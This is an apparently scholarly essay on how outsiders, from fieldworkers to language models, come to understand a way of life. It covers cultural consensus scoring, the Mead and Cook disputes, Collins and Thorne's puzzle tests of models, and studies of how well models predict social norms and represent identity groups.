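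Collins had also lost some of his ability to judge papers by their authors' standing among physicists, which the questions did not test. In 1996 the physicist Joe Weber published a paper linking gravitational waves he believed he had detected to bursts of gamma rays. When Collins asked scientists in the field about it, he found that only he had read it. They ignored it because they no longer trusted Weber's work, though the paper looked respectable enough that in 2015 a program that screens submissions to a physics server let it through. To know what the physicists would make of the paper, a reader had to know what they thought of Weber. By 2015 Collins no longer knew many of the people in the field well enough to judge their work this way. Of the 45 people whose emails he kept from two days in September that year, he roughly knew only twenty.

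An argument can be a harder test for an outsider than a quiz, because a good reply depends on what the other person has just said. In 2000 Collins argued with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish said that a forty-metre prototype had already reduced noise to the level they needed, and that the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity. When Collins later annotated the transcript, he challenged readers at this point to work out how he should reply.

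He had asked whether the prototype used power recycling, a technique for increasing the light in the detector, and Barish said it did not. The large detectors would need it. Barish agreed that a new configuration could bring noise that the prototype had not shown, but he thought engineers could deal with that noise. A reader may understand Barish's argument and still have no reply, rather like Wittgenstein's pupil, who continues a series correctly up to 1,000 and then goes wrong.

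### Scoring agreement

The judges in these games belong to the group and can recognise a good answer, but a fieldworker usually does not know the right answers, and her informants may disagree. In *Culture as Consensus*, Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986) devised a way to estimate how much each informant knows and which answers are correct according to the culture, using only the pattern of agreement among the informants. Researchers can also use the model to score the kind of prediction that Harris recommended.

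The basic idea is that people who know an answer will agree, while people who are guessing will agree only by luck. If tennis players and non-players answer questions about tennis, the players should agree with each other more often than the non-players do.

Suppose every question has *L* possible answers. An informant's competence, *D*, is the probability that he knows the answer to a question. When he doesn't know, he picks one of the *L* answers at random. Two informants with competences *D*₁ and *D*₂ can agree in four ways. The right-hand column shows how likely each is when there are two possible answers and the competences are 0.8 and 0.7.

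| How they come to agree | Probability | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both know the answer | *D*₁*D*₂ | 0.56 |
| The first knows and the second guesses right | *D*₁(1 − *D*₂)/*L* | 0.12 |
| The second knows and the first guesses right | *D*₂(1 − *D*₁)/*L* | 0.07 |
| Neither knows and they make the same guess | (1 − *D*₁)(1 − *D*₂)/*L* | 0.03 |

The last three rows add up to (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*, so the expected agreement is *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*. In the example, this is 0.56 + 0.44/2 = 0.78.

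If an outsider answers the same questions and agrees with the first informant on 82 per cent of them, then with *L* = 2 the product of their competences is 2 × 0.82 − 1 = 0.64. The first informant's competence is 0.8, so the outsider's is 0.64/0.8 = 0.8. This is higher than the competence of the second informant, who may have lived there all his life.

In practice the outsider doesn't know that the first informant's competence is 0.8. Their agreement gives her only the product of their competences, 0.64, which would also fit an informant who knows everything and an outsider with a competence of 0.64, or the reverse. To separate the two competences, she needs at least a third person. If she and the first informant each agree with a second informant on 78 per cent of the questions, the product for each of those pairs is 0.56. All three products fit only if she and the first informant each have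 a competence of 0.8 and the second informant has a competence of 0.7.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on questions with known answers, giving 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, 40 true-or-false general knowledge questions. The competences they calculated from agreement alone correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the method recovered the right answer to every question but one. Most of the students believed that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton, but it was Kirk Douglas. An outsider studying these students would be right to report Burton as their belief, but not as fact.

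### What a score of 0.8 leaves out

A score does not show where the outsider goes wrong. Suppose the questionnaire describes forty acts and asks whether each is cruel. Thirty-six are as simple as kicking a dog, and the other four are the cases where the outsider's first rule for cruelty failed, such as the students' party. If she still relies on that rule, she will get 36 right and those four wrong. After the correction for guessing, she scores 2 × 0.9 − 1 = 0.8.

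The first informant has the same score, but his attention might have wandered, so his mistakes could be anywhere on the list. They would agree on about 82 per cent of the questions. If somebody reread the questions to them more slowly, he would probably correct himself, while she would make the same four mistakes. Romney and colleagues assume that all the questions are equally hard. They found that the method still works when this is not quite true, but warn against relying heavily on its answer to any single question.

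They also assume that people answer independently, so that any agreement between them comes from what each knows about the culture. An outsider who learned the practice from the first informant will have learned some of his mistakes too. If she copied all his answers, they would agree on every question, and the formula would give her a competence of 1/0.8 = 1.25, which is impossible. Copying only some of his answers would still raise her score, but the error would be less obvious. It is therefore better to compare her with people who did not teach her.

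The most important assumption is that there is one shared set of answers. This sometimes holds, as when Susan Weller asked 24 people in a Guatemalan town which of 27 illnesses were contagious. All of them agreed that measles, whooping cough and smallpox were, and that six others, including arthritis, were not. Their average competence was 0.82, and differences in competence explained most of the pattern of agreement.

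Weller also asked people in the town which illnesses needed "hot" remedies and which needed "cold" ones. The 23 informants did not all agree on any illness. A single set of answers did not fit the data, and eleven informants got negative competence scores, which the model does not allow. The other twelve did not share a view either. Romney and colleagues concluded that the informants had no coherent set of beliefs about which kind of remedy each illness needed.

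The town had no agreed answers to the hot and cold questions, so an outsider who did badly on them would not have misunderstood the town. She would have understood it better if she had noticed that people disagreed. Many questions about values may be like this. If half the family thinks that a nephew was disrespectful at a wedding and the other half thinks that his uncle deserved it, an outsider who confidently gives either verdict has failed to see that the family is divided.

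### Mead, Freeman and the girls of Samoa

Romney and colleagues cited the recent dispute over Margaret Mead's account of Samoa as one reason for wanting more objective methods. Mead, then in her early twenties, had gone to American Samoa in 1925 to study adolescent girls. In *Coming of Age in Samoa* (1928), she reported that growing up there was less troubled than in the United States, and that many girls had casual love affairs before they married. The anthropologist Derek Freeman attacked her account in *Margaret Mead and Samoa* (1983), published five years after her death. He described a strict and often violent society that prized virginity and guarded it closely.

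Mead and Freeman had both done well by Goodenough's standard. Samoans honoured Mead with the title of *taupou*, or ceremonial virgin, though she was married. Freeman spoke the language, and a Samoan family had adopted him and given him a title. Each had learned to behave acceptably in one position, and people may have told each of them what they would tell anyone in that position. For example, girls had good reason to hide their love affairs from Freeman because he sat with the chiefs.

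The test of acceptance does not settle the matter either. Many Samoans rejected Mead's account and found it insulting. But a community can sincerely believe that girls should be virgins when they marry while some of its girls have lovers. People who object to an account of such affairs may be defending the rule, or they may not know about the affairs. Mead could have been wrong about how much Samoans valued virginity and still been right about what some girls did.

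In 1987 one of Mead's Samoan companions, Fa'apua'a Fa'amū, said on film that she and a friend had jokingly told Mead that they spent their nights with boys. Freeman made this the centre of a second book, in which he argued that the joke had misled Mead about the whole society. Her account is open to doubt, even though she took part in the conversation, because she was recalling it more than sixty years later and such affairs were an embarrassing subject for a respectable Christian woman.

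The American anthropologist Paul Shankman reassessed the dispute in *The Trashing of Margaret Mead* (2009) and later writings. He found that Fa'apua'a had given inconsistent answers when interviewers questioned her at greater length, and that Mead's field materials gave no sign that she had relied on the two women for what she wrote about adolescent girls. Mead had information from and about the girls themselves. Shankman still thought she had exaggerated how free Samoan girls were, and that Freeman had exaggerated the restrictions on them.

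Some of the errors, Freeman's as well as Mead's, came to light mostly because the notes and interviews survived for others to read. Malinowski's rule that fieldworkers should say what they had seen and what they had only heard also helps others find errors. What the girls did in 1926 is harder to establish. They could have settled much of it themselves if someone they trusted had asked them separately and compared their answers. By the time Freeman's book appeared, those still alive were old women, and he had worked mainly in another part of Samoa, years after Mead. Records of births outside marriage might have helped, as Harris's count of calves did, but they would not have shown any affair that did not lead to a birth.

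### Did Hawaiians take Cook for a god?

In January 1779 the British explorer James Cook anchored in Kealakekua Bay, on the island of Hawai'i, during the festival season for the god Lono. Hawaiians called Cook Lono, and priests led him through a ceremony at a temple. He sailed away in early February, but a damaged mast forced him to turn back. A few days later he tried to take the king hostage over a stolen boat, and Hawaiians killed him on the shore.

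The American anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued that Hawaiians had received Cook as a form of the god Lono. Cook had arrived at the right time and sailed round the island in the same direction as the god's procession. On this interpretation, his return alarmed them partly because the god's season was over. Gananath Obeyesekere, a Sri Lankan anthropologist working in the United States, rejected this in *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992). He argued that Hawaiians were practical people who could see that Cook was a man, and had honoured him as a chief. He thought the story of natives worshipping a European was a European myth. Sahlins replied in a 1995 book, accusing Obeyesekere of turning Hawaiians into sensible Europeans.

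The two men accused each other of opposite errors that recur throughout the argument about rationality. One was accused of finding exotic belief where there was none, and the other of explaining it away. A principle of charity does not help here, because whether it is charitable to say that Hawaiians saw a god in Cook depends on what a god was to them.

The Hawaiian word usually translated as "god", *akua*, covered a wide range of beings, and a very high chief could be partly godlike. Some Hawaiians might have been puzzled to be asked whether Cook was a god or a chief. An observer at the bay could have asked the kind of question that worked for breakfast and for kin terms. Would the priests have performed the same ceremony for a visiting chief from Maui? Would it have changed anything if Cook bled? The priests, the king's warriors and the people who supplied the ships with food could each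 have answered, perhaps differently.

Nobody recorded answers to such questions. The surviving sources are mostly the journals of Cook's officers, who knew little Hawaiian, and accounts by Hawaiians from decades later, when Christian missions had been running schools in the islands. Obeyesekere could attribute a Hawaiian text that called Cook a god to missionary influence, and Sahlins could reply that the same text described ceremonies that missionaries were unlikely to have invented.

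Even a promising piece of evidence fits both views. According to one officer, Hawaiians who returned part of Cook's body asked when Lono would come back. They might have asked this because they had taken Cook for Lono while he was alive. But Obeyesekere accepted that Hawaiians deified Cook after his death, as they did some of their chiefs, so the question fits his view too.

Obeyesekere wrote that growing up in Sri Lanka had made him suspicious of the story, because he knew of no South Asian people who had taken a European for a god. That was a good reason to look at the evidence again, and it is the kind of thing Merton thought one group of scholars might notice and another miss, but it was not evidence about Hawaiians in 1779. Hawaiians today have a better claim than either man to say what the story has meant to their people, but they cannot question the priests at the bay either. The dispute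 about Cook may never end, however many documents scholars compare, because tests that rely on participants' reactions cannot be used once the participants are dead.

### Matching the tests to the kinds of understanding

None of these tests was designed to show whether an outsider shares what moves the participants. The best evidence is probably what she does when she has no reason to keep up appearances, as with the cook's cheeseburger at home. Her unintended reactions are also useful. Evans-Pritchard can hardly have been trying to please the Azande when he lapsed into thinking of witchcraft.

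| Test | Reporting | Judging | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants accept her account | Good evidence, if they would have rejected a false one | Little evidence | None |
| She acts acceptably among them | Indirect evidence, since she may be unable to explain what she does | Good evidence, but only for the roles she has tried | Some evidence, if she acts the same way in private |
| She passes for a participant in conversation | Good evidence, if the judges know the practice well | Good evidence for the kinds of question the judges ask | None, since colour-blind people can pass |
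| Her answers agree with those of informants | Good evidence, if they share one set of answers | Good evidence for cases like those on the list | None |

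## What a language model learns from in place of fieldwork

Malinowski, Favret-Saada and Collins learned from people who could reply to them, whereas a language model learns mostly from text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, and it picks up the patterns in what people write. They then ask people to rate its answers and adjust it to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the number of people employed as raters in the tens of thousands.

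| What a fieldworker has | What training on text supplies | What people's ratings add |
|---|---|---|
| The local language, learned by using it | Fluency in languages with plenty of writing, and less in others | Polish in the languages the raters read |
| Presence when things happen | Descriptions and recordings that somebody chose to make | Nothing |
| Her own questions | Answers to questions that other people asked | Answers to one question, which reply is better |
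| Correction by the people she studies | Their arguments with each other and with earlier observers | Correction by raters, who may not belong to the people concerned |
| Something at stake, such as her welcome in the village | Accounts of what was at stake for others | Pressure to change, but no known loss to the model |
| A way of life of her own | Traces of a great many | The manners of a helpful assistant |

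### Whose talk is in the text?

A language model's training text about a way of life often comes from people who live it, whereas an anthropologist on her way to a village has usually read only what other outsiders wrote about it. On kosher kitchens, for example, the training text probably includes rabbis' rulings, recipes, family quarrels about who will eat in whose house, and memoirs by people who left the community. Few insiders have read that much. A model trained on this material is not clearly an outsider, at least not in the way Malinowski was in 1914.

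A language model is much more of an outsider to the Azande of the 1920s, because most of what has been written about them comes from Evans-Pritchard or from people who had read him. If he made Zande ideas look too orderly, a model will probably do the same. It may have even less material on witchcraft in the Bocage, because people who would not discuss it with an uninvolved visitor were unlikely to publish accounts of it.

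People who write a great deal about their own practice write mostly for each other and leave out what every reader already knows. Malinowski hoped to pick up this kind of knowledge by camping in the village. Some of it gets written down anyway, because newcomers ask. A woman who has just married into an observant family may ask on an internet forum which of the two sinks to use, and a dozen strangers will tell her things her husband's family never had to put into words.

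Ratings are the part of a model's training most like the villagers' corrections of Malinowski's manners, because they come from people and change what the model does next time. But the villagers were correcting him about their own manners, whereas a rater may know nothing about the people an answer describes. She may well prefer a fluent false account of a Trobriand custom to a clumsy true one. The social scientists who marked Collins's physics quiz had the same problem.

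### The paper the physicists ignored

Collins now argues, with the computer scientist Simon Thorne, that models lack the part of a practice that people pass on by talking. Their *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026) starts from a study in which Collins sent a small group of gravitational-wave physicists a paper in which a physics professor attacked the orthodox design of detectors, where light travels through a vacuum. One physicist admired how professional the paper looked, remarking, "This man knows how to write a scientific paper," but they all chose to ignore it.

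Collins asked them why and listed eight reasons. The first is his own, and the physicists gave the other seven. The right-hand column below, added for this report, suggests how much of each reason someone could get from print alone.

| Reason for ignoring the paper | What print might reveal |
|---|---|
| Their training had directed their attention elsewhere | Which journals physicists cite, but not what a supervisor tells a student to skip |
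| Something about the style was wrong | Possibly a good deal, since the style is on the page |
| They had never heard of the journal | How often anyone cites it |
| They had never heard of the author | How often anyone cites him |
| They had never come across this article, or a similar one by him | Whether other physicists discuss his work |
| He had little record of scientific accomplishment | His publications |
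| The journal and the paper kept citing the same few people | A count of such citations, but not how many are too many |
| It was a typical cranky attack on relativity, long past its sell-by date | Old rebuttals, and the silence after them |

Collins and Thorne say these criteria are almost entirely tacit, and physicists acquire them in small groups, mainly by talking. Models have no access to those conversations. They admit that a model might arrive at similar criteria from written sources, and the table suggests that it could get quite far. But they object that a purely statistical standard would reject every new idea, while physicists allow exceptions. One physicist mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein. Physicists considered Joe Weber's surprising claims about his detectors because he had earned respect.

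This is a good objection to a crude filter, but a model need not be one, since people have also written at length about discoveries that experts wrongly dismissed. Collins and Thorne do not report testing a model on the paper. They show how physicists reached their judgement, which leaves open whether someone could reach it by another route.

Their example of an early laser is more convincing. Builders who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. People who had spent time with a group whose laser worked tended to copy its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame, just above the top electrode. This kept the connecting lead short, which turned out to be essential. They could copy the habit without knowing why it helped, which became widely known only later. Until then, even someone who understood the diagram well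 would have needed luck to build a working laser from it alone.

Villagers have habits like this too, and may never write them down. There will always be unwritten habits, because people keep inventing new ways of doing things while the old ones are being written down. Collins and Thorne expect models to start learning from speech soon, if they don't already, and can imagine one listening to physicists as Collins did for 45 years. But they doubt that haphazard listening would be enough. Collins himself still could not make all the physicists' judgements, which they attribute to his never having served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole.

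### A goat after the apocalypse

If models depend on what people have written, we need to explain why they later solve puzzles they used to fail. Collins and Thorne discuss the Monty Hall problem, in which one of three boxes contains a car and the other two contain goats. The contestant picks box A. The host, who knows where the car is, opens box C to reveal a goat and offers a switch to box B. The contestant should accept, because the car is in A with probability 1/3 and in B with probability 2/3.

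In 2023 the blogger Colin Fraser gave ChatGPT a version of the Monty Hall problem in which the doors were made of glass. It still recommended switching, although a contestant could have seen where the car was. A year or so later, models got this right. Collins and Thorne presume that the models had absorbed internet discussion of Fraser's version, or that developers had put the answer in by hand. They don't think the models had become cleverer.

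To test this, they needed a puzzle that nobody had discussed. In April 2025 they asked 20 models about survivors of an apocalypse who play the Monty Hall game, and whether the contestant should switch. All 20 recommended switching. A few mentioned the apocalypse, but only in passing or to say that it made no difference. The researchers also explained the original problem and its solution to some people and then asked them the same question. They got 14 replies and discarded two that gave no reason and two that disputed the original solution. The remaining ten all raised the possibility that a survivor would rather have a goat.

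Someone who wants a goat should keep box A, which has a 2/3 chance of containing one, or ask for box C, where the goat is visible. One person did ask for C. Several people pointed out that a goat gives milk and meat, and another said there would be no petrol for the car.

The experiment was small and the comparison is not quite fair. The people had just heard the standard solution, so they may have taken the apocalypse as a hint that the researchers wanted a different answer. Switching is also right if the contestant still wants the car, as some of the ten noted. But the people asked themselves what the contestant would want, and none of the models did. Weber thought an observer must ask this question about any action, and thinking of it here took no special knowledge.

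Collins and Thorne's explanation fits the result less well than they suggest. People have written a great deal about what survivors of a disaster would need, so the models had text on the subject but failed to connect it with a famous puzzle. Collins and Thorne describe a similar failure, which they call overshadowing, where a model misses a change in the question because one standard discussion is so common. The writer Nikhil Anand told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that someone had put a dead cat in a box with a nuclear isotope, and asked how likely the cat was to be alive a day later. The model answered 50 per cent, as if he had asked about Schrödinger's cat. A model whose training text on the Azande comes mainly from one famous book might make the same kind of mistake about a Zande family today.

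The rival explanation is that models improve because they reason better, and Collins found some evidence for it. When he tried a version in which the doors were solid but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, ChatGPT handled it perfectly. The internet is unlikely to have covered this version, and Collins and Thorne call the success a puzzle. But the models in their panel that were designed to work through a problem before answering, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, also ignored the goat's new value.

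Collins and Thorne predicted that models would solve the apocalypse version within a year or two of its publication. But success would not favour their explanation, because better reasoning would also lead models to solve the puzzle. A better test would give each generation of models new, unpublished puzzles. Collins and Thorne would have a strong case if later models failed as often as earlier ones, but if failures kept declining, the written record could hardly be the whole reason. Nobody seems to have published a retest of the apocalypse puzzle on current models, and several generations have appeared since April 2025, so the 20 answers are weak evidence of how models would do now.

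### Standing and understanding

Enzo Fenoglio, of University College London, thinks no such test could settle whether a model understands. Fenoglio's *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) draws on Wittgenstein and the American philosopher Robert Brandom. On Brandom's account, a person who asserts something takes on a commitment. Others can ask for the person's reasons, hold them to what follows from the assertion, and stop trusting them if they were wrong. Brandom calls this mutual checking "scorekeeping".

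Fenoglio argues that when a person talks to a model, humans do all the scorekeeping. They decide whether an output is correct and answer for the consequences of acting on it. An output that nobody takes up has no standing. This would still be true with a more capable model, but people would forget it more easily.

Fenoglio holds that understanding is a status within a practice, and that only someone who can be held to account has it. Researchers can measure how accurately a model predicts what people will find acceptable, but he would not count even a perfect score as evidence of understanding. "No behavioral evidence can satisfy a positional criterion," he writes, and he intends the criterion to work this way. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the necessary position.

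Understanding a way of life probably doesn't require being held to account by the people who live it. Suppose a woman lies ill for a year in a room beside a village square, and nobody knows she is there. Through the wall she hears people insult each other, take offence and apologise, and she learns to tell which remarks will cause trouble. No villager can hold her to account for anything, yet she seems to understand their insults well. If they discovered her and started scolding her for her own remarks, her standing would change within an afternoon without her learning anything more about insults.

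The opposite case, in which someone has standing in a family but doesn't understand its customs, is more familiar. A foreign bridegroom may offend his father-in-law on the first evening and have to apologise without knowing what he did.

Fenoglio could reply that the woman behind the wall grew up among people who held her to account, and that she could not otherwise have understood anything she heard. This may be true, but it is a claim about how people come to understand, and we would need evidence to know whether a different kind of training could also produce understanding. He also describes understanding, in Wittgenstein's sense, as "a capacity exhibited in competent participation in norm-governed practices". If people exhibit understanding in what they do, then their behavior must be some evidence of it.

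Fenoglio also uses Wittgenstein's remark that if a lion could talk, we could not understand him. We might match the lion's words to things we know, but we would lack the shared background that *Verstehen* needs. The comparison does not suit a language model very well, because a lion would talk from its own life, while the model has no such life and its language comes from human lives.

His argument is much stronger as an account of responsibility. If a fieldworker wrongly tells a villager that his plan is cowardly, he can demand an explanation from her, and his friends may refuse to speak to her again. If a model makes the same mistake, the people who built or recommended it have to answer for it.

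### Fetching the slab

Other writers influenced by Wittgenstein are more willing to say that models use language in some sense. Fenoglio reports that W. J. T. Mollema accepts them as language users in a functional sense but thinks it a mistake to attribute psychological states to them as well. Wallis (2026) argues in *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* that models "do" language without understanding it.

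Wallis starts from a community of builders that Wittgenstein imagined, in which a bricklayer calls out "slab!" or "block!" and a child learns to bring the right one. At first the child can associate "slab" with a way of carrying without knowing that it names a kind of thing. If the bricklayer often asks for three blocks and then a pyramid, the child may fetch the pyramid before being asked. The bricklayer will suppose that the child knows he is building a tower, when the child has only remembered what usually comes next. Wallis thinks that language models likewise capture "cultural intelligence" by predicting the next step in a practice.

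This account helpfully explains how someone could judge correctly before being able to report anything, but Wallis's child has carried the slabs. A model trained on text is almost the reverse case, because it has learned what follows the word "slab" in sentences and can define a slab without ever having lifted one. Wallis recognises the difficulty, and suggests that models have recommended glue on pizza because they have never tasted glue. The advice may have started as a joke, which anyone who had eaten pizza would have recognised.

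### A library or an observer?

Farrell and colleagues deny that large models are agents, which would mean that they are not observers either. They class the models with writing, markets and bureaucracies, as technologies that let people use what other people know. A market price sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know about a product, and a shopper can act on it without learning the details. Similarly, someone who asks a model to help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters the model was trained on.

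On this view, a person who asks a model about the kosher kitchen is consulting the people who wrote about kosher kitchens, through a summary that loses some of what they wrote. She is the outsider, and whether anyone understands depends on what she does with the answer. Farrell and colleagues expect models to be most accurate about situations that are common in their training text and least accurate about rare or new ones. This suggests that the summary will be worst for places that outsiders have written little about, which is where anthropologists have mostly gone.

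They acknowledge that later systems might be more like agents. Their comparison fits a model that only stores and rearranges what people wrote. It fits less well when the model asks somebody a question and chooses the next one based on the answer, which a library catalogue doesn't do.

### When the model asks the questions

Harris held that emic findings had to come from questioning participants. A language model trained only on text has not questioned anyone, even if that text includes many interviews. It is in the same position as the analysts he complained about, who worked from published lists of kin terms.

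Models have begun to conduct interviews themselves. Anthropic, which develops the language model Claude, tested a version of Claude as an interviewer on 1,250 professionals, including 125 scientists. Then, in one week of December 2025, the company invited everyone with an account to be interviewed. According to Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, 80,508 people in 159 countries took part, in 70 languages. Anthropic believes this is the largest qualitative study anyone has conducted.

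The interviewer asked everyone the same list of questions and made up follow-up questions in response to their answers. Many people first said they wanted to get more done at work, which is all a questionnaire would have recorded. When the interviewer asked what they hoped this would make possible, some turned out to want more time with their families.

By Harris's criterion this counts as questioning participants, but the findings are only partly emic. Anthropic chose the questions, and Claude then sorted each person's main wish into one of nine categories, such as "life management", none of which came from the participants. Asking people for the hope behind their first answer also assumes there is one, and some may have thought of it on the spot. All the participants were Claude users, and Anthropic notes that the sample probably leans towards people keen on new technology.

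One participant published his whole interview in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. He said he wanted to be like a symphony conductor, and the interviewer kept returning to the image. It also asked him for a particular occasion, as Malinowski advised, and got a detailed story about adding a feature to an app. Later he described being "lost in a pretty bad mental space" for a few days after confiding in a chatbot. The interviewer replied that losing his sense of self must have been frightening. He had not mentioned losing his sense of self, but he did not correct the interviewer and answered the next question. A participant's failure to object is poor evidence that an interviewer, human or AI, has understood him.

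Researchers have only begun to compare models with human interviewers. Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a model or a trained but inexpert human. The interviews took about as long in both groups, but the model asked more than twice as many questions, and students wrote about 65 per cent more text in response to it. Some students skipped questions, all of them in the model's group. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software, reports that answers to the human interviewers were slightly more specific, at 3.8 against 3.5 on a five-point scale. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 41 students could easily miss a real one. The model was small by current standards, so a newer one might do better. These results don't show whether either kind of interviewer understood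 the students.

A more relevant comparison is between the model's questions and an expert's. *Capturing Inner Experience At Scale* (2026) describes a model, built with the founder of the interviewing method it uses, that interviews people about their inner experience. The developers gave it what participants had said in old interviews and compared its next step with the expert's. This tests whether the model can judge new cases as a skilled interviewer would, but it cannot show how the participants would have answered a different question. The developers also tried the system on participants simulated by language models and on researchers who acted as participants.

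Malinowski asked the questions, took the corrections and remembered them. With a model, these jobs may be split among different systems and people. The interviewer in Anthropic's study talked to each person once, other versions of Claude sorted the transcripts, and a small team of researchers wrote up the results. What a participant taught the interviewer will affect a later model only if somebody includes it in that model's training. The system for studying inner experience, however, keeps a profile of each participant and uses it in the next session.

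Anthropic now tells participants that it may email them the published findings and compare their answers if they take part in more than one study. A participant who reads that she wants "life management" could then object that she doesn't, but only after the interview is over. Rosaldo's friend told him he was wrong about headhunting while they were still talking, so Rosaldo could ask him what he meant.

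## How well language models predict people's judgements of behaviour

In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as reading in church, crying on a bus or doing a jigsaw puzzle at a job interview. Each of 555 Americans rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers then asked language models to estimate the average American rating of every scenario.

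In May 2025 they tested GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model released that February. Its estimates were closer to the average rating than those of any of the 555 participants. In August they tested three other models, which did nearly as well.

| Model | Tested | Average miss, in points | Participants it beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | May 2025 | 0.68 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 0.76 | 99.5% |
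| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0.81 | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 0.87 | 98.0% |

The participants could answer only in whole numbers, which put them at a slight disadvantage. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, the models still beat between 96.0 and 99.6 per cent of participants.

### Opinions and estimates

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because the models estimated the average rating while the participants gave their own ratings.

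Suppose five people rate an act 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. The mean is 5, so their ratings differ from it by 3, 1, 0, 1 and 3 points. A model that predicts 5.5 is off by only 0.5, which is closer than four of the five people. But none of the four has misunderstood the norm. The person who answered 2 was asked only for her own view, and she may know that most people are more tolerant than she is.

Where opinions vary, any good estimate of the average judgement will be closer to it than most individuals' own judgements are. If the researchers had surveyed another 555 Americans, the averages from that second survey would probably have predicted the first survey's averages better than nearly everyone who took part in it. Predicting better than individuals therefore does not by itself show that a model understands norms.

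Strimling and his co-authors acknowledge the difference. They argue that someone who rates how appropriate an act is reports a norm she thinks others share, not just her personal taste. This is partly right, since a person who calls shouting in church inappropriate is describing how people are expected to behave there. But people can also describe a norm accurately and reject it, like the woman from the strict village who knows which dresses her neighbours will call unchaste.

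The same four researchers later made a fairer comparison. In *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), 320 people estimated American norms for the 555 scenarios, as the models did. The six models tested still clearly did better than the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if they had been asked whether the act was right or wrong. The main finding therefore holds, although beating the average person is a smaller achievement than beating almost everyone.

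The estimates in the first study accounted for between 82 and 91 per cent of the variation in average ratings from one scenario to another. This is good evidence that models can judge at least simple cases. Few people have probably written about jigsaw puzzles at job interviews, so a model has to work out the answer from what people have written about puzzles and interviews separately. The estimates are not evidence that a model shares people's reactions, since it could rate crying on a bus accurately whether or not it can feel embarrassed.

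### Mistakes that models have in common

The models often erred in the same direction. The table lists four of the scenarios on which GPT-4.5 was least accurate and shows how many points too high or too low each model's estimate was.

| Scenario | Average rating | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |
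| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that the participants thought of hymns and scripture when they pictured someone reading in church. People generally disapprove of mumbling, but at the movies it is the considerate way to talk. Films and novels may make kissing at the movies seem more welcome than it is to people sitting nearby. The researchers say these explanations are guesses. The last row of the table also shows that one model can make a mistake that the next does not.

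Averaging the estimates of several models improves accuracy less when the models share mistakes. If *n* estimates have errors of typical size *s*, and any two of the errors correlate at *r*, the typical error of their average is *s*√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*). Among the four models, pairwise correlations ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of about 0.49. At that mean, averaging four models would reduce the typical error by only about a fifth, and averaging any number of them could not reduce it by more than about 30 per cent. Averaging the estimates of four people with uncorrelated errors would halve the typical error, and averaging those of a hundred would reduce it by nine-tenths.

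The 2026 follow-up found that individual people made much larger errors than the models, but the errors differed from person to person, so averaging people's estimates made them much more accurate. Averaging the models' estimates helped little. The best estimates came from combining people with models, because people and models make different mistakes. *Wisdom from Diversity* examined responses to headlines chosen to bring out bias and found that simply averaging several models could make the bias worse.

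An outsider who gets the same answer from three models should therefore not treat it as three informants agreeing. She would do better to ask a few participants as well.

### Speaking for a group

A model can predict the average rating exactly without capturing how much people disagree. The mean rating of an act is 5 if ten people all rate it 5, but also if five rate it 1 and five rate it 9. The American study scores a prediction of 5 as perfect in both cases.

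In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models reproduce the differences within a group, and whether they speak for the group as its members do or as outsiders imagine its members would. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, based on race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as members of a group, and others as they thought a member would. The researchers then told four models to speak from each group's perspective and compared the results with both sets of answers.

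One question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. The researchers measured similarity in six ways for each of the four models, giving 24 comparisons per group. The models were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of the 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the pattern remained for non-binary people and people with impaired vision and appeared for women and Generation Z, but the models misrepresented White people in only 15 of 48 comparisons. The researchers found no such effect when the task was to say whether a message was offensive.

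Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 wrote that it could not fully see "the images of crowds at the border". In this example of an outsider's imitation, the model applied the only detail it had about the speaker to a question about policy.

The researchers think this happens because people seldom announce their identity when they write, whereas text that names a group often comes from outsiders. This limits the advantage a model gets from reading what insiders wrote. A woman asking a forum which sink to use in a kosher kitchen need not say that she is an observant Jew. If a user tells a model to speak as an observant Jew, its answer may draw more on what people write about observant Jews than on posts like hers. Wang and colleagues found some support for this explanation when they replaced the labels "Black man" and "Black woman" with typical names.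 The answers usually moved closer to those of Black participants but did not fully match them.

The models also made groups too uniform. On nearly every measure, a hundred answers from a model varied less than a hundred answers from people. When answering as non-binary people, for example, models often described how hard it is when others ignore their pronouns, but one non-binary participant called the subject "a bit complicated" and used both "he" and "they".

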